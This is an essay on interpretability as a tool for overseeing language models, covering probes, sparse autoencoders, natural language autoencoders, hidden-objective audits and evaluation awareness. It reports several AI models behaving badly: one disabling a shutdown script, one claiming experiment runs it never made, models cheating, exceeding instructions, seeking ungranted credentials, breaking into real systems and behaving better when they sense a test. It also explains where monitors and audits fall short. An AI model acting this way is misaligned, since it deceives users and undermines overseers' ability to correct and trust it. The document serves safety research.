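Researchers have begun to check a model's written reasoning against its activations. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations, to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied to activations from before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning. Probes applied to activations from after the reasoning did better. This suggests that the model has often begun to use the hint before it writes anything, and that its activations contain evidence of this that the text lacks.

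Lindsey and colleagues asked in 2025 whether unfaithful reasoning leaves traces in the network that are similar enough across prompts for software to detect. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. For each token of the reasoning, their method describes in words how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer. They then train a classifier on these descriptions to recognise unfaithful reasoning and show where it begins. The method also worked on other sets of questions and other kinds of model.

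Such checks require access to the model's activations. Anyone with enough computing power can run them on a model with public weights. The developer of a closed model such as Claude can also run them, but users have only the model's text.

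## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders and its change of aims

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that they had recognised harmful requests less well with SAE features than with a linear probe, a much simpler tool. They had spent much of the previous year improving SAEs, which, unlike linear probes, break a model's activations into features that people can name. The team cut back its SAE research, and in December 2025 it announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks.

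### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. Researchers label a set of prompts as harmful or harmless, run the model on them and record the activations at one layer. They then choose a weight for each number in the activations, and a constant b, so that

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. Activations of (2, 1) then score 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which counts as harmful, and activations of (1, 3) score 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which counts as harmless.

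Probes take very little compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. But a real probe has thousands of weights, and nobody can tell from them what it responds to. It may respond to harmful intent, or to something that merely accompanied harmful intent in the training prompts. Researchers therefore also test probes on prompts of a different kind from those used in training.

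### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the DeepMind test on a version of Gemma 2, a Google language model with public weights. They took harmful and harmless prompts from two public collections and made the task harder in two ways. First, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text meant to stop a model from refusing, for example by asking it to play a role. Second, they made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

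The training set had 4,046 prompts. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and included two new jailbreaks and new innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

The researchers expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts because it was trained directly on the labels. They expected SAEs to have the advantage on unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

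The researchers scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did noticeably worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

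In another experiment, the researchers trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of on the activations themselves. The table shows how much worse this probe did than the ordinary one.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE with further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

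The SAE had therefore lost information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but did matter for unfamiliar ones.

The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. The probe was almost perfect, so an SAE could at best have tied with it. SAEs had also helped the probe. When the researchers looked for the SAE features that best separated their two collections, they found one that responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final test. Otherwise the probe would presumably have learned to rely on them, much as the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME relied on the word "Posting".

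### Why a method that names features can lose

An SAE is trained without labels to reconstruct activations from few features, so it keeps strong patterns and can drop weak ones, even those that matter to a user.

Suppose three numbers in the activations stand for topic, tone and intent. A harmful prompt gives (10, 5, 0.5) and a harmless one gives (10, 5, 0). If the SAE's penalty λ is 2, representing the intent in full adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the loss and removes an error of only 0.5² = 0.25, so leaving it out gives a lower loss. Even if the SAE reproduced topic and tone exactly, its copy of the harmful prompt's activations would be (10, 5, 0), the same as for the harmless prompt. The error is only 0.2% of the squared size of the activations, but no classifier could recover the intent from the copy. A probe on the original activations that used only the third number would make no mistakes. DeepMind's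 SAEs penalised the number of active features rather than their strength, but this penalty can also cause weak features to be left out.

SAEs can also divide concepts awkwardly. In a problem called feature absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, an SAE might have one feature for danger and another for bombs, but only the bomb feature activates when a prompt mentions a bomb. Someone monitoring the danger feature would miss those prompts.

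Smith and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or SAEs may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as real ones, so using few features would not protect against the accidental ones. They suspect a mixture of causes, but their experiments could not separate them.

Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against treating an SAE's features as a list of the concepts a model works with. If a researcher labels a feature "harmful request", the label describes the texts in which the feature was active, but the feature may not be active for every harmful request the model recognises. Its inactivity therefore gives an overseer only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised a harmful request.

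### SAEs against simple methods

Comparisons on other tasks have mostly had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE-based classifiers on many data sets. According to Smith and colleagues, these classifiers rarely did best, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong or possibly when data were scarce. Simple methods also found accidental patterns in the data about as well as SAEs did. The study shares two authors with Smith and colleagues' own, so the two aren't fully independent. Anthropic's researchers found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAEs did.

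*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the feature directions or the patterns of activity were constrained to random values. The partly random SAEs did almost as well.

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying texts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
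| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This shows that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, a problem that some saliency maps had too. It doesn't prove that trained features are meaningless.

SAEs also did poorly in a steering test reviewed by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. They scored 84.5 with a direction calculated from differences in average activations and 42.3 with SAE features. The two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Results can also depend heavily on the prompt. In a study of sentiment, an SAE-based method gained 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another.

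### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, gives several reasons for abandoning complete reverse-engineering. SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, and larger SAEs keep capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can take over its work, which hides what the first part was doing. Current models also write long reasoning, use tools and hold conversations, so researchers have far more to explain than the choice of one next word.

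Neel Nanda, whose team wrote the statement, helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

The team proposes to measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models in place of goals they cannot yet test. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. In 2024 the team mostly measured how accurately its SAEs rebuilt activations and how few features they used. It learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues similarly warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on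 the tasks people care about.

A proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. The team therefore recommends checking regularly whether success on the task would still be evidence of progress towards the goal.

Researchers should also start with the simplest method. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read the model's stated reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always allowed it. A model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its behavior, but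 the researchers had tested this explanation by changing the prompt and did not need to look inside the network.

The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a particular person. But it thinks researchers who already know what they want to study are better off collecting examples of it.

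### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models that would find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Amodei argues that testing a model's behaviour or asking about its intentions is an unreliable way to find these problems, because a deceptive model may also deceive its testers.

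Anthropic's stated goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, but feared this might be too late, because extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

As of December 2026, the goal looks far from met. In their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities. They say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Those are the failures that worry Amodei most.

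Anthropic could still meet a narrower version of the goal. DeepMind's probe detected harmful intent very reliably, but researchers first had to define the problem and collect thousands of examples. A "brain scan" of a model is supposed to find problems that nobody has examples of yet.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time. A debugger shows what the program is doing at each step, so it can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. Gao also argues that understanding should outlast any single model, and that developers can't tell when a safety method will stop working unless they know why it works.

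Gao argues that ambitious research has its own ways of measuring progress. For example, researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still does the task. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team did this in new models trained to have few connections, and has not yet shown that the method works on existing models.

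The discussion below Gao's essay includes another argument for the ambitious programme. If developers train a model until a probe stops flagging it, they may remove the problem, or they may leave it in a form the probe misses. People who understood how the problem arose could correct its cause.

Critics of the pragmatic programme also say that proxy tasks cannot guide basic science. One commenter on DeepMind's statement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had the theories. In a 2026 essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, another critic argues that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and a better score end up prioritising the score.

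Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research sometimes produces the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they think too many researchers already prefer it. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm any insight. Two weeks seems very short for basic science, although the team allows extensions, and longer periods for slower research.

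The two sides differ less than the word "ambitious" suggests, since both want measurable progress. Gao would measure the quality of the explanation, while DeepMind's team would measure what people can do with it. Gao's stated aim of full understanding is harder to defend because, as another commenter objected, nobody can hold every detail of a large model in mind. To be certain about even one answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make that answer wrong.

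### Whether large networks reduce to small mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard AI models as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. They argue that if a paragraph could describe what the model does, developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model.

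A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often where AI systems cause harm. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

This argument is strong when applied to summaries of a whole model, but weaker for explanations of a single behaviour. For example, the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 fits in a paragraph and leaves out some detail, but it still allows rough predictions.

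Hendrycks and Hiscott exaggerate when they call the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, lists several improvements that came from such research. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new method of explaining image networks to build one of the best image classifiers of the time.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott propose studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to monitor or change a model. Linear probes and steering work in a similar way, so DeepMind's results support the proposal. But researchers who use these methods usually have to know what they are looking for.

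### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even if a small mechanism explains a behaviour, researchers may not be able to tell which mechanism it is. Consider an invented network with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. It should answer "true" when exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. It has four units:

- P = max(0, A + B)
- Q = max(0, A + B − 1)
- R = max(0, A − B)
- S = max(0, B − A)

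The network answers "true" if P − 2Q + R + S is greater than ½.

| A, B | P − 2Q | R + S | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

A researcher can get the right answer every time by keeping only P and Q, or by keeping only R and S. One who keeps P and Q could report that the network checks for "at least one, but not both", while one who keeps R and S could report that it checks for "A without B, or B without A".

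Both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, but either can lead to a wrong prediction. The researcher who found P and Q would expect the network always to answer "false" if P were switched off, but it would still answer correctly because R and S do the same job. The researcher who found R and S would expect "false" if both inputs were ½, but the total would be 1 and the network would answer "true".

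Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in networks they had trained. One network computed XOR with two layers of three units. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as expected under each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. In a wider set of experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as layer size increased from two units to five.

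One reply is that these networks are tiny and may have spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, so a language model that does many things might leave less room for alternatives. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that language models may differ, but say someone would have to show this.

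Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. In their experiments this did not narrow the choice to one, and using one unit fewer is a poor reason to prefer one explanation over a completely different one. Stricter tests seem more promising. Researchers could require that an explanation either account for every part of the network or include evidence that the parts it leaves out have no effect. In the invented network, this requirement would rule out both partial explanations, because all four units affect the total.

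The pragmatic reply is that several explanations can be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the behaviour. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison only works if the explanations agree in every case that matters, and the two partial explanations of the invented network disagree when both inputs are ½. A developer trying to fix a known fault may be satisfied with either explanation, but an overseer who wants to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations has more reason to care which is right.

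### What a useful tool proves

A tool can do its task well without showing how a model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate several claims that people often treat as one: that a feature's description predicts when the feature is active, that the model uses the feature, and that the feature is useful for some task. Each claim needs its own evidence. DeepMind's probe showed that Gemma's activations contain information about harmful intent, but it did not show that Gemma uses this information to decide whether to refuse.

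Steering can also mislead, although it seems to provide better evidence because it changes what the model does. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain this with an example from earlier research by Makelov and others. A simplified version has two numbers, p and q. The number p is 1 when a text is about a woman and −1 when it is about a man, but no later part of the model uses it. The number q is always 0 in ordinary text, but the model would write "she" if q were 1. The model normally chooses pronouns in some other way.

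A researcher now looks at the direction in which p and q rise together. A text about a woman gives (1, 0), which sums to 1, and a text about a man gives (−1, 0), which sums to −1. To make the text about the man match the text about the woman along this direction, the researcher adds 1 to each of its numbers. The result is (0, 1), and the model writes "she" about the man. The researcher might conclude that the model uses this direction to choose pronouns, although it never does so in ordinary text.

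When critics raised this problem about one popular method, its defenders replied that the method still let people predict and control a model's behaviour. That is a good defence of the method as a tool, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does when nobody is editing it. By the "what if" test, the researcher can answer questions about edits in this direction but would be wrong about its normal role.

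For practical work, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe to detect something known, and trying directions taken straight from the activations to control it. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want one set of features for exploring many questions. SAEs therefore suit an overseer who suspects a problem with a model but has no examples of it on which to train a probe. The overseer can use SAE features to decide where to look, but still has to check any findings by other means.

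## Looking inside Claude models before release

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on whether auditors can find what is wrong with a language model without being told what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to discover it. Three succeeded. Anthropic has since started studying activations as part of its tests before release, and it publishes some of the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany its models.

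### A model with a planted motive

The planted motive was to earn high scores from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. According to Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about the mistakes through made-up documents and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited others that it had not practised. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that they supposedly earned high scores, so the researchers could be confident that the model was pursuing high scores in general. They also trained it never to admit this motive.

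All four teams could question the model, and three also received a sample of its training data. After a first round of investigation, Anthropic showed them one odd behaviour and asked what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. Only the three teams with training data identified the motive.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the SAE features it activated. One feature was active on training documents about reward models' mistakes, and the team used these documents to find the full list.

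At first the researchers thought the team had extracted information that the model had learned but would not output. They then typed the same sentence into a semantic search tool, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and found the incriminating documents just as easily. The SAE was more useful when an auditor started from an example of the model's odd behavior. When the model wrote an omelette recipe with chocolate, a search for similar documents found only more recipes, but the features active during the writing included some for reward-model mistakes. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

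Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams, and a small set of documents may not explain a real fault. But the team without training data failed, which is a bad sign for outside overseers, who usually wouldn't have that data either.

Anthropic later tested the audit it runs on new models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher using an automated auditing tool classified all five correctly within two hours. The tool alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured it. Models that conceal something are harder to catch. In *Auditing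 Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that auditors could not reliably identify which models were underperforming on purpose.

### Turning activations into text

SAE features still need a person to interpret them. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study and works as follows:

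1. Researchers record the activations h at one layer of the model, at one token.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of up to a few hundred words.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Its attempt is ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor is trained directly to reduce the error. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

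To judge the result, the researchers calculate the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

Suppose activations consist of two numbers, with a mean of (1, 1), and the real activations are (3, 1). Guessing the mean gives a squared error of 4. If the reconstructor returns (2, 1), the squared error is 1, and the share of variation explained is 1 − ¼ = 0.75. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions from text missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

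A description can score well without being true or even readable, because the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers now start by training both copies on readable summaries. When they paraphrased the finished NLA's descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

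Another Claude model wrote the summaries by reading a text and guessing what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser therefore starts out by imitating these guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces biases they have not studied.

### Checking the descriptions

Several experiments suggest that the descriptions reflect something real in the model. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations.

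With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit may just have made that word more likely. A second test avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its background instructions indicated a reward for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit named no number, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour depended on small details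 of the prompt, and it did not seem to occur when the researchers used the model through Anthropic's public interface.

The NLA was most useful in investigating why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the question plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired an English translation of a question with an answer in the original language. This is better evidence than the couplet because the descriptions led to a prediction about the training data that the researchers could check without the NLA.

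The NLA's descriptions also contain made-up details. Its description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Its description of a text on Korean history referred to a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors were common, and further training did not reduce them. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and seek confirmation elsewhere.

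These rules of thumb come from statements about the input, which anyone can check against the input, but nobody can check statements about the model's reasoning that way. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer something from the activations that the original model did not. For example, if a description mentions suspicion, that could be the verbaliser's own conclusion.

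Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, reports that an automated auditor with an NLA but no training data found the model's planted motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress on the task that the team without training data failed in 2025, although the auditor still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts.

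The auditor also had help it would lack with a new model. The researchers had trained its NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model mistakes. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them. The NLA the researchers evaluated for Claude Opus 4.6 reads a layer at that depth. It would not necessarily miss a hidden motive, since different models may store information at different depths. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to read.

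### Whether the model takes the situation for a test

Developers learn much of what they know about a model's behaviour by testing it in invented situations. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it resorts to blackmail. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that such a situation is a test. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

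In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion. However, the NLA's description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never stated any suspicion. It also found them on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. In real conversations with users who had agreed to let their data be used for training, the figure was less than 1%.

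Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare these results with the model's beliefs, which nobody can observe. Instead, they changed things that should make a model more or less suspicious. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from awareness, and rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. The signs of awareness generally moved in the expected direction, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

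These experiments support using NLAs for comparisons, such as finding which of two tests looks more artificial to a model. They do not show that the model believes it is being tested 26% of the time. The researchers counted a transcript if the NLA detected signs of test awareness at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens, so checking 100 tokens would probably have given a higher figure. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it.

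Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) applies the method to a more capable model. In the company's main audit, an AI system plays the user and sets up situations that might bring out bad behaviour. The researchers removed the situations that openly mentioned testing and looked in the rest for signs that the model was aware of being tested. They found no signs in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clearer ones in 7.6%. In most of the clearer cases, the model did not put its awareness into words. For comparison, the researchers checked 465 coding sessions from inside the company and found signs in seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%).

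In one audit scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the danger of nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser's description included the phrase "safety evaluation context". On its own, the reply looks like a principled refusal, but the description may make a reader wonder whether the model would have refused a real buyer.

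The description is weak evidence on that point. The scene is so improbable that a system trained on a large part of the internet would probably associate it with safety tests. A model can represent that resemblance without the resemblance affecting its answer.

The researchers also built a linear probe for awareness by comparing activations for prompts that described a situation as a test with activations for prompts that described the same situation without calling it a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the judgements based on the verbaliser's text, so at least one of the two methods must often have been measuring something other than awareness. Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both methods clearly flagged, and took its published examples from those.

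The two methods based on activations also disagreed about another training session. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for graders. They trusted the descriptions because there were so many of them, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. They may well be right, but they would probably have concluded the same thing if the verbaliser had repeated one mistake at many tokens.

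### Whether awareness changes behaviour

An overseer needs to know how much better a model behaves because it recognises a test. To measure this in an early version of Mythos Preview, researchers used steering to weaken directions in its activations that represented testing, monitoring and behaving differently under observation, then repeated the audit. The model mentioned testing less often and behaved somewhat worse, with the largest change in its willingness to help people with harmful requests. Steering in unrelated directions had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance.

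Even with weakened awareness, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This suggests that awareness made the audit results look a little better but did not explain most of the good behaviour. The conclusion depends on how completely the steering removed the awareness, which nobody can measure directly. The researchers could not steer much harder without the model's output degenerating.

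They were less successful at explaining how training had changed the model. They took transcripts in which it had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had them continued by both the finished model and the version that existed after the first stage of training on text. The finished model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the earlier version, but it deceived and acted destructively slightly less often.

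The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features. The same feature often had a different effect at different stages of training, and the features that became more active were not clearly the ones that influenced the behaviour. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for phrases typical of the behaviour, which led them to examples that had rewarded it. Access to training data had also been more useful than access to features for the four teams in 2025.

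Even a feature with a clear label can have an unexpected effect. One feature responded to unsafe and risky code. When the researchers strengthened it in a session where the model had searched for credentials it had not been given, the model searched less, because it more often recognised the search as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered searching and did the task by ordinary means. In this case, an overseer relying on the label could have wrongly predicted that strengthening the feature would increase risky behaviour.

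### Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a more automated procedure. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Monitoring software first flagged transcripts as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model. A Claude-based investigator then read these transcripts with the help of an NLA and looked for places where the NLA's descriptions differed from what the model had written, or went beyond it. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

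In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and proposed two strategies. It reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", but it had run nothing and had no tool for running code in that session. At this point the NLA's descriptions included the phrases "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

A careful reader could have spotted the false claim from the transcript alone, but the NLA suggests that the model represented the result as invented while reporting it. This matters to a developer, who would probably use different corrections for a model that confuses plans with results and one that knowingly makes results up. The claim was equally misleading to the user in both cases, because the user could see only the reply.

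In other transcripts, the model left out a warning even though its activations represented it as important, or acted as if the user had approved a step they had not. Sometimes it seemed to have decided on a harmful action before it wrote the reasoning that supposedly led to it. This fits the evidence from other models that stated reasoning can come after a choice instead of producing it.

Anthropic had seen similar patterns in earlier models and concluded that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern. It lists ten patterns but does not report how often each occurred, so readers have little basis for judging this conclusion. The investigator also mainly examined transcripts of behaviour that had already raised concern. This is a limitation because looking inside a model would be most valuable where its behaviour seems harmless.

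In the audits of these newer models, an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the judge linked the awareness to something the model chose or did. The table shows the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the system card for version 5.2.

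| Model | Transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns and did not require any effect on behaviour.

If the judge is right, awareness influenced some choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2. That figure does not measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. In the essay, cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The objection is fair, since an overseer could correct for a known effect but can do little with a frequency. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, the model may notice a test but should act as if the consequences may be real. If the model always did so, even an awareness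 rate of 100% would be harmless. Repeating the steering experiment from April on each new model would help show how close it comes to behaving this way.

### The break-ins that came to light in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four incidents. They do not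 include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

Anthropic had found this kind of recklessness in its audits months earlier. In the April card for Mythos Preview, it highlighted rare cases in which early versions had taken reckless actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far by essentially all available measures, but warned that its methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems. It rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than before.

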